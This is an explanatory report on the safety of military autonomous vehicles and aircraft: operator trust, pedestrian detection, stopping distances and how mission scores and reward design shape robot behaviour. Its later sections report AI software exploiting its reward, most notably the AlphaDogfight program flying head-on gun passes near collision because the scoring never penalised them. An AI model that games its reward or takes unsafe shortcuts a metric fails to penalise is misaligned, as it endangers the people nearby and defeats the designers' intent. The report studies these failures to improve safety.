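The soldiers did many tasks by hand despite substantial training on the automation, so good gunnery scores are weak evidence of how well the autonomy worked. In discussions after the exercises, soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability. The vehicles were at an early stage of development, had technical faults and could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode.

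The crews' low trust ratings could have been accurate. Brewer and colleagues do not report how often the vehicles drove dangerously, so it is unclear whether the crews trusted them too little. The ratings also came from a handful of soldiers and varied widely.

Gunners who had not used the self-driving feature still considered it a problem. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, a vehicle could keep a bad reputation after engineers had fixed it, or a good one in places where it did not work.

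### A questionnaire for armed robots

General trust questionnaires may not suit weapons, because most were developed with civilians. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by the US Army's armaments centre to write a better one. The centre collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live firing with armed drones and a four-legged robot. The centre asked them to compare the machine with a human "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding harm to their own side.

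The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and found four groups. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the plan, another whether it was dangerous or negligent, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. They concluded that the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

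The separate group for danger still suggests that soldiers can consider a robot both good at its job and dangerous, so a single trust score could hide the answer that matters most for safety.

Soldiers had good reasons to doubt the robots during live firing. One event ended when all three drones had broken, and the four-legged robot malfunctioned before two of its six operators could finish a practice round. Comparing soldiers' trust before and after these failures would help test whether it matched the robots' reliability, but the centre has not yet published that comparison.

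In *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, Mezzacappa (2025) reports that soldiers most often asked engineers for weapons that were simple and reliable and did not slow the unit down. They also wanted emergency stops and a display of the system's status. One soldier wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Like management by consent in the Florida simulation, an emergency stop makes people less dependent on the software, though it does not make the software more reliable.

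### How much trust does the situation require?

People may take control from a machine because the situation has become riskier, even if their trust in it has not changed. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a trust threshold, the amount of trust a person needs to leave the machine in control. They intervene when the threshold rises above their trust.

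The aircraft was a small two-seater that could fly with or without a pilot aboard. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed recordings from about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023, then estimated their trust and their threshold on a scale from 0 to 1.

The threshold was low while the aircraft taxied, rose during take-off and was highest during landing. When the risk seemed high, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. During cruise, trust gradually grew because the software followed the planned path more precisely than the pilot could and gave a smoother ride.

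Pilots' trust in the software did not always match how safe it was. A sudden dip of the nose just after take-off worried them even when it was safe. In tests that rocked the aircraft on purpose, they accepted larger movements when they were flying it themselves, although they knew that the software had finer control. Pilots also sometimes took over on the ground because they were impatient with how gently the software accelerated and braked. An army would therefore be wrong to count every takeover as a sign of distrust.

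Similarly, an operator might let a ground robot drive itself along an empty road but take over near a school, without changing their opinion of its software. Taking over makes sense only if the operator would drive better there, and manual operators in the model city might not have driven better than the software.

The participants had conducted the original flight tests themselves. They rated their trust long after the flights, partly by inferring it from recordings. Their hand positions and takeovers in those recordings are firmer evidence than the trust curves.

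### Did anyone ask the people nearby?

The Fort Carson ratings came only from vehicle crews. The flight-test study's respondents were all pilots and engineers, although a pilot aboard the aircraft was also at risk if it failed. The armaments centre came closest to surveying people beside the robot, since most of its participants were infantry soldiers who might have to fight next to a robot. However, its published results do not separate the soldiers who operated the robot from those who stood nearby.

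None of these studies asked civilians, who can judge a robot only by what they see. Ososky and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot's appearance changed how reliable, intelligent or aggressive people thought it was. A resident who has seen a robot stop for people may step in front of it, expecting it to stop again, without knowing whether an operator or the software was driving it the first time.

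## How does a robot detect people and stop in time?

To stop for a resident who steps in front of it, a robot has to detect an object, classify it as a person, track it, predict its path, decide to brake and come to a halt. Braking is fairly predictable. A vehicle that detects someone 50 metres away can normally stop in time at 40 km/h, but not at 80 km/h. Detection is much less dependable, especially when people are crouching, standing still or partly behind plants.

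### From laser pulse to brakes

Many ground robots carry a laser scanner, which Army papers call LADAR and most others call lidar. It sends out pulses of light and times their reflections to map the surfaces around the vehicle as a cloud of points. *Moving object detection with laser scanners* (Mertz, Navarro-Serment and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Carnegie Mellon University system used these points to find people near Army robots.

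The software removed reflections from the ground and grouped neighbouring points into objects. It matched each object with one from the previous scan, then estimated the object's velocity with a Kalman filter, which combines a predicted position with a new measurement.

To pick out the people, the software scored each object on its size, how far it had travelled, and how steady its size and speed were. Vegetation scores badly on steadiness because its outline keeps changing from scan to scan. The scores combined as

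*person score = size × distance travelled × √(steadiness of size × steadiness of speed).*

Because the formula multiplies the scores, one low score can make the result low even when the other three are high. For example, a walking person who scores 0.9 for size and distance and 0.8 for both kinds of steadiness would get 0.65. If that person stood still and scored only 0.1 for distance, the result would be 0.07.

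In tests, the software recognised moving people 80 percent of the time, and 75 percent of the objects it labelled as people really were people. It had difficulty with people who stood still. A later version used the full three-dimensional shape of each object and did better, especially with stationary people.

Once the vehicle has a person's position and velocity, it can predict whether their paths will cross. At 40 km/h it covers 50 metres in 4.5 seconds, and a pedestrian can walk about 6 metres in that time. Someone waiting at the kerb has a velocity of zero, so a planner that uses only velocity would predict that they stay there. A more cautious planner would slow down for anyone close enough to reach the vehicle's path before it passes.

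### Crouching, leaves, camouflage and smoke

| Person | Detecting | Classifying | Tracking and predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching or lying | A low shape can disappear when software removes the ground | The outline differs from that of a standing person | Getting up changes the person's shape and speed at once |
| Behind vegetation | Leaves block the view or merge with the body | A visible arm or leg may not be enough | The track breaks each time the person disappears |
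| Camouflaged | Cameras pick up little contrast | The software may label the person as a bush | Patchy detections give a poor estimate of speed |
| In smoke | Smoke scatters laser light and reduces camera contrast | Fewer points and less detail remain | The track may not resume until the smoke clears |

These failures affect the last two steps, because a vehicle cannot decide to brake for someone it has not detected, and a late detection leaves less room to stop.

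Classifying objects matters more off-road than in a city. A cautious vehicle could brake for any solid object on a paved street, but on a forest track it has to drive over grass and push through branches, so it must identify which objects are safe to hit. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) point out that lidar alone cannot distinguish people from some plants that a vehicle should drive over.

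Researchers filmed people in orange and apple orchards from a tractor and a pickup truck, and labelled 76,662 images. The people stood, walked, crouched, climbed ladders or worked among the branches. The researchers used mannequins to represent people who had fallen in the vehicle's path. Three leading detectors for city pedestrians performed worse in the orchards than they had in cities. When less than 30 percent of a person was visible, even human viewers often could not find them without seeing the surrounding frames.

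A robot that follows infantry will probably face harder cases than those in the orchard dataset, because soldiers deliberately take cover in vegetation and the orchard workers were not trying to hide. The dataset also includes only 11 people.

Camouflage research has concentrated on recognising vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) includes pictures of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting and camouflage designed for several wavelengths. In close-up pictures taken from the ground, the vehicles were generally easy to see, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A robot can avoid hitting a vehicle without identifying its type. A soldier in camouflage is much smaller, and mistaking a soldier for a bush could be fatal if the robot drives through bushes.

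### Why the Army combined lasers, cameras and radar

The Army's safe-operations programme combined laser ranging, cameras and millimetre-wave radar. *Safe Operations of Unmanned Systems for Reconnaissance in Complex Environments* (Kott, Wellfare and colleagues, 2011) reports that this combination limited the mistaken identifications that occur with a single sensor.

The three sensors have different weaknesses. Lidar measures position and shape precisely, but the number of points that land on an object falls with the square of its distance (Morris, Hoffman and McLean, 2008, *LADAR-Based Vehicle Detection and Tracking in Cluttered Environments*). A person who returns 40 points at 25 metres would return about 10 at 50 metres. Cameras add colour and texture but need light and contrast.

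Radar works through smoke and fog because their particles are too small compared with its wavelength to affect it much, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a survey of recent work. The particles affect lidar most and also reduce camera contrast. However, much of the evidence comes from simulation. In one experiment, researchers imitated smoke by deleting lidar scans. This tests how well a vehicle keeps track of its own position without those scans, but not whether it can find a person in smoke.

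Radar can also use a single reflection to measure how fast an object is approaching, whereas lidar software has to compare several scans. The team behind Boss, the driverless car that won a 2007 US government race, added radar partly to get velocity estimates sooner, according to Mertz and colleagues.

The benefit of combining sensors depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose two sensors each miss 20 percent of people, and their misses are independent. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor detects a person, it misses 4 percent of people but also brakes for the false alarms of both sensors. If it brakes only when both detect a person, it has far fewer false alarms but misses 36 percent. Misses are rarely independent, because a soldier behind a wall is hidden from both the camera and the laser.

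Designers can also use each sensor where it works best. The research institute SRI built a system that could detect moving pedestrians up to 50 metres away from vehicles travelling at up to 40 km/h. *Multi-Modal Pedestrian Detection on the Move* describes how the system used lidar up to 30 metres and a pair of cameras beyond that. At night, lidar narrowed the search area in images from two infrared cameras. Thornton, Hoffelder and Morris (2008), in *Multi-sensor Detection and Tracking of Humans for Safe Operations*, combined lidar with thermal video to find people who were crouching, lying down or partly hidden. A warm body can stand out in a thermal image even when its shape is unusual.

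### The Army and NIST tests

The Army Research Laboratory ran a series of studies on detecting people from moving vehicles, several of them with NIST. An early one, which the laboratory ran with General Dynamics, used mannequins. The Experimental Unmanned Vehicle drove past stationary and moving mannequins, other vehicles, barrels, fire hydrants and poles while seven algorithms tried to pick out the mannequins and vehicles. An abstract published by SPIE, an optics society, gives the results for the three most promising algorithms:

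| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability of detecting a mannequin or vehicle | 0.64 to 0.85 |
| Probability of misclassification | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| Minimum distance at detection | 19.38 metres |
| Minimum time to react at 20 km/h | 3.5 seconds |

Even at the best of these detection rates, an algorithm misses about one object in seven. The algorithms detected moving mannequins slightly more often than stationary ones, as did the Carnegie Mellon software.

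In September 2007 the researchers replaced the mannequins with people and tested eight algorithms. The people walked towards and away from the vehicle, crossed close to one another and briefly went out of view. They followed set routes so that the encounters were the same for each algorithm.

To score the algorithms, the researchers needed to know where everyone actually was, so NIST put radio tags on the participants' hats and tracked them to within about 20 centimetres over areas as large as 400 by 200 metres. *Performance Measurements for Evaluating Static and Dynamic Multiple Human Detection and Tracking* (Bodt, Camden and colleagues, 2010) also describes a live display that helped the team catch errors while collecting data. The independent record of positions is a major strength of the tests because a robot's own log omits the people it missed.

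*A final evaluation of pedestrian detection and tracking from a moving platform* (Bodt and Camden, 2010) compared six algorithms in the last test, held at NIST's Maryland campus in 2009. The test varied vehicle speed, pedestrian speed and the amount of clutter. It recorded correct detections, misclassifications, false detections, the distance at which each algorithm first detected a person and how long it kept track of them. Everyone stood upright in the main study, so its scores describe easier cases than the smaller side trials, which covered groups, curved paths, hidden paths and other postures.

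NIST judged in this period that sensors and algorithms did not yet meet the Army's requirements for safe operation, in or out of cities, and that detecting people from vehicles travelling at up to 80 km/h remained a recognised risk.

### Have detectors improved since?

Cameras and image-recognition software have improved a great deal since 2009, but an Army trial in July 2022 had some of the same problems. Three companies brought four-legged robots to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Childers, Millemaci and colleagues (2022), in *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment (IATA) Final Report*, assessed how well the robots could detect people around buildings and along an overgrown trail.

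- **Company A:** The robot struggled at 140 metres and had to move to within about 40 metres to detect people reliably. Even then, it consistently detected only one of three actors, who was 188 cm tall. The evaluators suspected that the software ignored people below a certain height.
- **Company B:** The robot detected almost everyone at 140 metres. It lost one person who entered the grass and another who crouched in plain view, though it kept track of the crouching person when the operator repeated the run with the camera zoomed in.
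- **Company C:** The thermal camera often detected people before the colour cameras did. In one run the colour camera never detected the person at all, possibly because of the sun's position.

If Company A's software did have a height limit, it would be dangerous on a vehicle that has to avoid children or crouching soldiers. Zooming in helped Company B's robot, but a zoomed camera covers less of the scene and could miss somebody standing beside the vehicle. The robots were guarding an area, so the results do not give a collision rate. They do show that a long detection range for people who are standing or walking does not reliably predict how well a robot detects people in other positions.

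*HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a camera that detects clothing by how it reflects different wavelengths of light, without relying on the body's shape. In a simulated search for disaster victims, it found clothing laid on the ground in unusual shapes, where a standard neural network failed. It also kept track of a person in unusual postures when the network's detections became unstable. This could help detect people who are lying down, although the search test used clothing as a stand-in for people. Military uniforms may be harder to detect because many are made to reflect near-infrared light the way foliage does.

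### Sensors that reveal the vehicle

Lidar and radar send out light and radio waves, which an enemy can detect. Radar is especially exposed because its signal has to travel to the target and back. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the signal reaching an enemy receiver weakens only with the square, so the enemy may detect the radar from much further away than the radar can detect a person.

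This has led the Army to fund a camera-only design. *New Personnel Safety System for US Army Autonomous Ground Systems* (Rees, 2023) describes a $1.7 million contract with Charles River Analytics for a system called ASIMOV. It is meant to track people all around the vehicle, day and night, and to tell friendly people from hostile ones, without lidar or radar. These are the developer's aims, not test results. The Army has also paid for a 360-degree safety system on its light robotic combat vehicle, according to *Stratom Safety System to be Used in New U.S. Army Unmanned Vehicle* (Robotics 24/7, 2022).

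A vehicle that uses only cameras is harder to find, but it can't measure distance as precisely as lidar or see through smoke as radar can. Some of the added risk falls on people nearby, including civilians who gain nothing from the vehicle's concealment. Using cameras alone also makes less sense for a teleoperated vehicle, because the radio signal that carries its video may already reveal it. As a compromise, a vehicle could carry all three sensors and switch off lidar and radar only where hiding matters more than avoiding people, such as on a reconnaissance mission through uninhabited land.

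### How far does a vehicle travel before it stops?

A vehicle's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking:

*d = vt + v²/(2a)*

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the deceleration. The table assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds when software brakes. For a remote operator, it adds 0.5 seconds for the radio link and 1.5 seconds for the person to react, for a total delay of 2.5 seconds. These values are illustrative, not measurements from a particular vehicle.

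| Speed | Braking alone | Total when software brakes | Total when a remote operator brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h | 2.5 m | 5 m | 14 m |
| 40 km/h | 15 m | 21 m | 43 m |
| 80 km/h | 62 m | 73 m | 117 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. SRI's *Pedestrian Detection from Moving Unmanned Ground Vehicles* gives a range of 50 metres. At 40 km/h, the vehicle would stop with 29 metres to spare. At 80 km/h, it would need another 23 metres and would still be travelling at about 49 km/h when it reached the person. With these assumptions, it could stop within 50 metres at speeds up to 65 km/h.

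A remote operator driving at 40 km/h who noticed a person as soon as they came within 50 metres would stop with only 7 metres to spare. Looking away for two-thirds of a second would use up that margin.

Deceleration also depends on the ground. If mud or gravel halved it to 2 m/s², the software's stopping distance at 40 km/h would grow from 21 to 36 metres.

In the mannequin test, a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h would have needed about 7 metres to stop, and 19 metres were available. When the promising algorithms detected something at that speed, the vehicle usually had enough room to stop. The larger danger was that they would miss it. A long detection range also doesn't help when a person steps out from behind a truck 10 metres ahead, where software could stop the vehicle in time only at speeds below about 26 km/h.

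### How sure should the robot be before it brakes?

Detection software usually gives each object a confidence score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which the vehicle responds. With a lower threshold, the vehicle misses fewer people but makes more needless stops. In the 2022 trial, Company A's robot reported only detections scoring above 50 percent. One pedestrian scored 51 percent, so with a slightly higher threshold the robot would not have reported that person to the operator.

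The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a person in the vehicle's path, *M* the harm of failing to stop for a person and *S* the harm of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice if

*pM > (1 − p)S, or equivalently p > S/(S + M).*

A 50 percent threshold for braking makes sense only if hitting a person and stopping needlessly are equally bad. If hitting a person is 99 times as bad, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability that a person is in its path is above 1 percent. Company A's threshold controlled alerts to a guard, where a false report does little harm and a miss is not immediately fatal, so copying it for a vehicle's brakes would be a serious mistake. Designers also need to check how often objects with a given confidence score turn out to be people, because these scores are often inaccurate as probabilities.

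Lowering the threshold soon becomes impractical because it produces too many false detections. At the setting where the Carnegie Mellon software recognised 80 percent of moving people, it also mislabelled 2.7 percent of other objects as people. Each scan contained about 31 other objects, so the software reported nearly one false person per scan, and a vehicle that braked for every one would barely move.

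Designers can remove many false alarms by ignoring objects outside the vehicle's path or waiting to see whether a detection lasts. Mertz and colleagues also tested their software as a warning system on city buses, where a splash of water lasting 0.2 seconds triggered an alert. Dust, bushes and sloping ground caused other false alerts. In five hours of driving, 43 of the 67 most urgent warnings were false, or about nine an hour. Most of the false ones came from wrong velocity estimates, and a milder warning would usually have been correct.

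Waiting for a reliable velocity would have prevented some of these errors, but it would also have delayed real warnings. Braking half a second later at 40 km/h adds 5.6 metres to a vehicle's stopping distance.

When a robot is unsure whether it has detected a person, slowing down first is often better than braking fully or doing nothing. A vehicle that slows from 40 to 16 km/h cuts its stopping distance from 21 to 5 metres. It can then take a closer look while still able to stop, and a false alarm delays it by a few seconds.

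### When detection fails

A remote stop lets a person halt the vehicle when its software has missed something. In the 2022 trial, the evaluators had to stop Company A's robot by hand when it behaved erratically in tall grass and rolled over. Its obstacle avoidance had apparently reacted to the grass, so the team decided to teleoperate it through such vegetation with its vision sensors off. That was reasonable for a small robot on a test site, but on a heavy vehicle it could remove the automatic protection for anyone hidden in the grass.

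A remote stop needs a working radio link. Company B's robot ran off its route several times, most likely because of the delay between operator and robot. It then lost contact when it fell and damaged its radio cables, and an operator could not have stopped it by radio after that. Engineers commonly solve this problem by having the controller send a regular signal and making the vehicle brake if the signal stops arriving. The stop should also work when the main driving computer has frozen, and armies need to prove by testing that it does.

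The designer has to choose how long the vehicle waits before it treats the link as lost. Waiting one second at 40 km/h adds 11 metres to the stopping distance, while a much shorter wait would halt the vehicle at every brief interruption. Once the link is lost, the vehicle has to stop, retrace its route or carry on alone. Stopping is usually safest for pedestrians, but it could strand a wounded soldier under fire, and an enemy who jams the signal could choose where the vehicle stops. Driving on without a link is defensible only if the vehicle can detect people by itself, because nobody can intervene if it misses one.

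Speed limits are the simplest protection because they work even with mediocre sensors. The next table uses the same assumptions to show the highest speed at which a vehicle can stop within a given distance.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed when software brakes | Highest speed when a remote operator brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 17 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h | 22 km/h |

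A teleoperated vehicle moving among troops would therefore need to travel at little more than walking pace to stop within 5 metres. This speed limit should also apply wherever people might be hidden, such as beside tall grass or parked trucks.

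## Why can a robot succeed in its mission and still endanger people?

A robot can complete its mission and still endanger people because most measures of mission success don't include people's safety. A supply run counts as complete whether the vehicle gave a pedestrian plenty of room or missed them by a few centimetres. If an army favours whatever scores best on these measures, it can end up with more dangerous driving even though nobody chose to accept the danger.

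### What mission scores leave out

Injuries are rare, so they barely change an average. Suppose one robot hits one in every 500 people it encounters and another hits one in every 10,000. The first avoids hitting anyone in 99.8 percent of encounters and the second in 99.99 percent. They would look almost identical on a chart of overall accuracy, but the first robot is 20 times as likely to hit someone it encounters.

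Some scores ignore bystanders altogether. In the RoboLeader convoy experiment, a vehicle could have passed within centimetres of a civilian without affecting the results.

Omitting human safety from the mission score matters more when software learns from that score. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that earn the most reward. If passing close to people saves time and carries no penalty, training will tend to produce that behaviour.

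### Where the operator's attention and time go

Autonomy can free some of an operator's attention, but the operator usually needs it for a mission task, such as searching for armed targets in the RoboLeader experiment. Even an operator who wants to watch for bystanders may not see them because, as Barnes and colleagues note, a robot's video gives a poor view of its surroundings.

Time pressure has a similar effect. A 10 km trip takes 30 minutes at 20 km/h and 15 at 40 km/h, but under the braking assumptions used earlier, the higher speed increases the stopping distance from about 7 metres to about 21. The commander saves 15 minutes on every trip, while the longer stopping distance matters only on the rare trip when somebody steps in front of the vehicle. Ukraine's points system for robot missions could also encourage speed. Near the front, though, driving slowly gives enemy drones more time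 to find the vehicle.

### Protecting one group at another's expense

Drivers have a personal reason to slow down, because they may get hurt in a crash. When nobody is aboard, an army may run the vehicle faster or send it down streets it would otherwise avoid. Suppose that in 10,000 supply runs, crewed trucks would injure 30 soldiers and 1 resident, while robots would injure 5 soldiers and 10 residents. Total injuries would fall from 31 to 15, but ten times as many residents would be injured.

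Reconnaissance can shift risk in the same way. DARPA's *URSA* describes a programme at the Pentagon's advanced research agency to send autonomous systems into cities ahead of foot patrols, to look for hostile people before soldiers came into contact with them. This reduces the risk to the patrol but creates a new risk for any civilian whom the software wrongly flags as hostile. People would still make the final decision on how to respond to a threat, so the civilian's safety would depend partly on how carefully they checked what the software had flagged.

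Stopping for a pedestrian can also expose a convoy to ambush, and some rules in the Florida simulation made the robot drive on for this kind of reason. In a hypothetical convoy carrying three soldiers, a stop might add a 1 percent chance of an attack that injures all three, or 0.03 expected injuries. If driving on has a 50 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian, it adds 0.5 expected injuries, so stopping is much safer overall. If the sensors have found only a vague shape with a 1 percent chance of being a person in the way, driving on adds 0.01 expected injuries and is safer than stopping.

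This comparison counts a soldier's injury and a civilian's equally, which not everyone would accept. Even so, it suggests that the threat of ambush can justify driving on in doubtful cases, but rarely when a person is in plain view. The case for driving on is even weaker if nobody is aboard the convoy, because stopping then risks only vehicles and cargo.

### A fast robot and a cautious one

Which robot an army buys can depend on how the robots are scored. In an invented example, two robots each attempt 1,000 missions and meet two people on each one. They differ only in their policy, the rule for what a robot does in each situation.

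| | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 950 | 880 |
| Encounters with people | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of striking the person | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected number of people struck | 4 | 0.2 |

If the army counts only completed missions, it will choose the fast policy. It could instead combine both results in one score by deciding that each strike cancels out *c* completed missions:

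*Score = missions completed − c × people struck*

The fast policy scores higher if

*950 − 4c > 880 − 0.2c, or equivalently c < 70/3.8 ≈ 18.4.*

The fast policy scores higher when *c* is 10 (910 to 878), but the cautious policy scores higher when *c* is 20 (876 to 870). An army that chooses the fast policy accepts one more person struck for about every 18 extra missions. An engineer who sets *c* to 10 makes that choice for commanders, few of whom would openly say they accept it.

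The alternative is to make safety a constraint that the robot must meet before anyone compares mission results. If the army allows at most one expected strike per 1,000 missions, it must reject the fast policy, whatever *c* is and however many missions the policy completes.

Someone still has to choose the limit and what to measure it against. If the robots met only one person every two missions, the fast policy would strike one person per 1,000 missions, which is just within the limit. An army that tested the policy on quiet roads could then use it in a busy town, where it would strike four times as many people as the limit allows. A limit of one strike per 2,000 encounters would be equally strict in the original example and would rule out the fast policy in both places.

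A limit also has drawbacks. It doesn't distinguish between safer and less safe robots that all meet it, and it can be so strict that a robot can comply only by staying parked. A sensible compromise is to reject any robot that exceeds the limit, then use a weighted score to compare the rest.

### Writing a price or a limit into software

Route-planning software can treat danger as a penalty or as a limit. With a penalty, it adds each route's travel time to its risk multiplied by a weight, then picks the route with the lowest total. With a limit, it discards every route that is too risky and picks the fastest of the rest.

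When software learns from rewards, engineers usually discourage dangerous behaviour by including a penalty in the reward. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) explains that, for robots that learn to move, engineers can fix the weights of the penalties in advance or let them adapt during training. Either way, dangerous behaviour may still bring a higher total reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that software with a penalty of 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if the expected reward elsewhere is greater. Even a small gain can outweigh the penalty when a collision is unlikely. A 1-in-200 chance of a collision lowers the expected reward by only half a point, so software that can gain one point by hurrying will hurry.

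The same book presents the standard way to write a limit, the constrained Markov decision process. The software receives a reward for useful work and a separate cost for harm, and training looks for the policy that will

*maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d,*

where *d* is the most harm the designer will allow. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. An army could set one for soldiers and another for civilians, so that protecting soldiers could not make up for injuring residents.

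This limit applies to an average, so software can use up all the risk the limit allows. In the two-robot example, the cautious policy is well below the limit of one expected strike. The army could use the fast policy on 21 percent of missions and the cautious one on the rest, which would raise completed missions from 880 to about 895 and bring expected strikes to exactly one. If all the fast missions went through the same neighbourhood, its residents would face the fast policy's full risk even though the fleet as a whole met the limit. Setting a limit for each neighbourhood would prevent this.

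With the mixture, each additional strike the army allowed would let it complete about 18.4 more missions, a rate called a Lagrange multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) cites a method in which a penalty is equivalent to a limit if the penalty's weight is larger than the largest multiplier. Here, the penalty would have to subtract more than 18.4 missions for each expected strike above the limit.

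Engineers rarely know the multiplier beforehand, and it changes with the streets and the task. The form of the penalty also matters. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as one based on the square of the excess, typically matches the limit exactly only if its weight is infinite. In the example, a penalty of 10 missions times the square of the excess would leave the best mixture 0.92 strikes over the limit. Raising the weight from 10 to 100 would reduce that to 0.09, but very large weights can make training erratic and the robot needlessly cautious.

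Other methods from 2025 try to avoid choosing a weight by hand or make the choice less critical. *Safety Modulation* (2025) reduces the reward only when the software's expected cost exceeds the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a bonus for staying within the limit that gradually turns into a penalty as the software breaches it. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) builds the whole task out of constraints so that training can balance them automatically. All three still depend on the designer to decide what counts as a cost, so none will reduce close passes unless the designer includes them.

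Designers also have to decide whether to limit average harm, limit the worst outcomes or forbid violations entirely, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses. Suppose two robots each injure 10 people in 10,000 missions. The first injures one person in each of ten missions, while the second injures all ten in one mission by driving into a crowd. Their average harm is identical, but a limit on the worst outcomes would distinguish them.

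Forbidding violations entirely works best for things the robot controls itself, such as its speed. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tests for this kind of software, counts breaking a speed limit or leaving a permitted area as a violation, as well as colliding with something. Counting these other violations also helps training, because collisions are too rare for the software to learn much from them. A military robot's training could count a violation whenever the robot was moving too fast to stop before reaching the nearest person, which would happen far more often than a collision.

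### The winning tactic in DARPA's simulated dogfights

Software has won simulated air combat by means that safety rules forbid. In August 2020, software from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another in the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) attribute its success to "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks".

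In simulated air combat, Heron's software flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*. It scored 213 kills against other software and lost 16 times. Human pilots are not allowed to fly this way in training. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01* requires student pilots to stay at least 500 feet (150 metres) from other aircraft, or 1,000 feet (300 metres) when practising gun attacks, and prohibits head-on gun attacks. Another U.S. Navy training text bans gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose because the aircraft might collide.

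The contest's scoring helps to explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and almost directly in front of its nose. The damage per second was

*(3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500.*

An attacker did 0.8 points of damage per second from 1,000 feet away, the closest distance the Navy guide allows, and 1 point per second from 500 feet. An aircraft lost if it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet, but the scoring had no penalty for nearly colliding with the opponent.

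Pope's team, from Lockheed Martin, came second. Its software switched between three styles of flying, each learned from a different set of rewards. In one style, the software tried to get behind the opponent. It could earn up to 3 points for a good gun position and lose up to 2 for getting too close, but the penalty was meant to stop the aircraft from overshooting its target. The other two styles had no such penalty, and no reward for being behind the opponent rather than in front. In those styles, the software learned to attack "from all sides, including head on".

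Low flying was different, because it lost fights and Pope's team penalised it in all three styles. Including a hazard in the score can reduce it without eliminating it. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the contestants' software repeatedly crashed into the ground at first but improved as the contest went on. One of the four finalists still crashed three times on the last day.

The case is limited as evidence about safety because nobody was in danger and the Navy's rules are for training. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* tells pilots that in real combat they also have to consider the enemy, such as one who can fire forwards during a head-on pass. Heron's tactic might therefore be reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft at war. The tactic also relied on the software having the exact positions of both aircraft, which made very close passes easier than they would be in the air.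 But the software did what the score rewarded, and the designers had not put the training rules into the score.

Software trained in simulation often receives a reward only at the end of a fight, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way for behaviour that experts consider good. DeMay and colleagues warn that these extra rewards can also encourage behaviour nobody intended. For example, a ground robot that earned points for staying close to its convoy might learn to stay close when it should brake for a pedestrian.

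### How DARPA added safety rules for real flights

The next stage put people in both aircraft. In December 2022, developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first such tests of AI against a human pilot.

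*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that the programme's software consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team had to add those rules before the live flights. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team also wrote safety algorithms for the software, sometimes revising its flight controls within a day.

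The aircraft already had separate protection, which The Air Current describes as a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. These limits are constraints because the software cannot override them by performing well in the fight. Human pilots train under a similar rule. In the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a "knock-it-off" call ends all tactical manoeuvring when flight safety is at stake, no matter who is winning.

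The team also increased the danger gradually. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finally flew nose to nose, passing no closer than 2,000 feet (610 metres). The programme made 21 test flights, and the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights. The head of the test pilot school told The Debrief that the software broke no training rules.

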